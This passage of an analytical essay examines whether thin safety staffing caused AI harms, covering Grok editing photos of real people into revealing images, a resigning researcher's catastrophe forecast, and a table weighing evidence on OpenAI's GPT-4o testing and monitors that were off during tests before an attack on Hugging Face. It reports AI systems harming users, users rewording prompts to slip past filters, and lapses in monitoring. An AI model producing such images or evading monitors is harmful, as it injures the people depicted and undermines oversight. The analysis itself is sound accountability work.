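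Some failures are impossible to foresee, and a small trial is a sensible way to find them. Such trials work as long as the first failure of each new kind is small enough to learn from. Robinson doubts that first failures will stay that small. The attack on Hugging Face supports his doubts because it harmed another company before OpenAI knew about it.

### Images made with Grok

In the first weeks of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to make them appear to be wearing little or nothing. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. CNN reported in January, citing an unnamed source, that xAI's safety team was already small and had lost several people in the previous few weeks. Critics suggested that this was why xAI had not prevented the images.

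X first responded by blaming its users, warning that anyone who asked Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Connecting the product to the harm is easier here than in the GPT-4o cases because Grok made the images itself, so nobody has to work out what a victim would have done without it. If CNN's source was right, the departures also came early enough to have contributed.

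It is harder to show that the team's size led to the missing safeguard. People had been making fake nude images with AI for years, so even one person testing an image tool could have foreseen this use, and a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for missing it. A shortage might explain why the filters were weak, since users keep finding new wordings and someone has to keep updating the filters to catch them.

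Management's choices are a strong alternative explanation for the harm. xAI had launched a "spicy" setting for sexual content in August 2025, and CNN's source said that Elon Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image tool. A larger safety team might have recommended a block and been refused. The company announced new restrictions within weeks after governments began to investigate, which suggests it could have acted earlier. However, restrictions are easier to announce than to make effective, and more staff might have helped make them work.

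Comparing xAI with other companies would also not settle whether weak safety work caused the harm. A company with a bigger safety team might produce fewer such images because its managers had banned them. The best evidence would be xAI's own records of who tested the image tool, what they recommended and how managers replied.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026) reported his accusation in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to Financial Express, he warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

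Coxon's claim is a forecast, so nobody can test it by looking for the cause of a past event. An audit of how many people work on safety at AI companies would not prove him right or wrong either. Companies with large safety teams might still fail to control their models, and companies with small ones might be lucky or face an easier problem than he expects.

A staffing fact can still change a forecast. For example, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and think a severe shortage of safety staff is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Learning of such a shortage should raise that person's estimate to about 18 per cent. But "twice as likely" is a guess, and people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same staffing fact.

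Critics quoted by Financial Express call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, and they are partly right. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone, so humanity surviving the decade would not prove him wrong. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, put the chance at about 50 per cent, but survival would not refute that either. Experience inside AI companies does not seem to settle the figure, since the same article reports that Anthropic put it at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Researchers who make such forecasts could give people more to judge them by if they also predicted smaller events with dates, such as how many times AI agents will break into outside systems next year.

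### What would decide each claim

| Resource fact | Harm | Strongest link | Weakest link | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested GPT-4o under time pressure, though it denies cutting corners | Suicides and delusions among users | Logs of what ChatGPT told them | That more time would have led OpenAI to test long conversations | The 2024 test plan, and OpenAI's later decisions about long conversations |
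| OpenAI's monitors were not running on the July tests | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI's finding that its current monitors would have raised an alarm over a day earlier | That the monitors were off because of a shortage, and that staff would have acted on an alarm | Records of why the monitors were off, and an independent trial of the July versions |
| OpenAI reportedly closed its Preparedness team in late July, which it denies | The attack on Hugging Face | None | The closure came after the attack | The dates are enough |
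| xAI's safety team was small, according to an unnamed source | Sexualised images of real people | Grok made the images | That managers would have let a larger team block them | Dated staff lists, test results and managers' replies |
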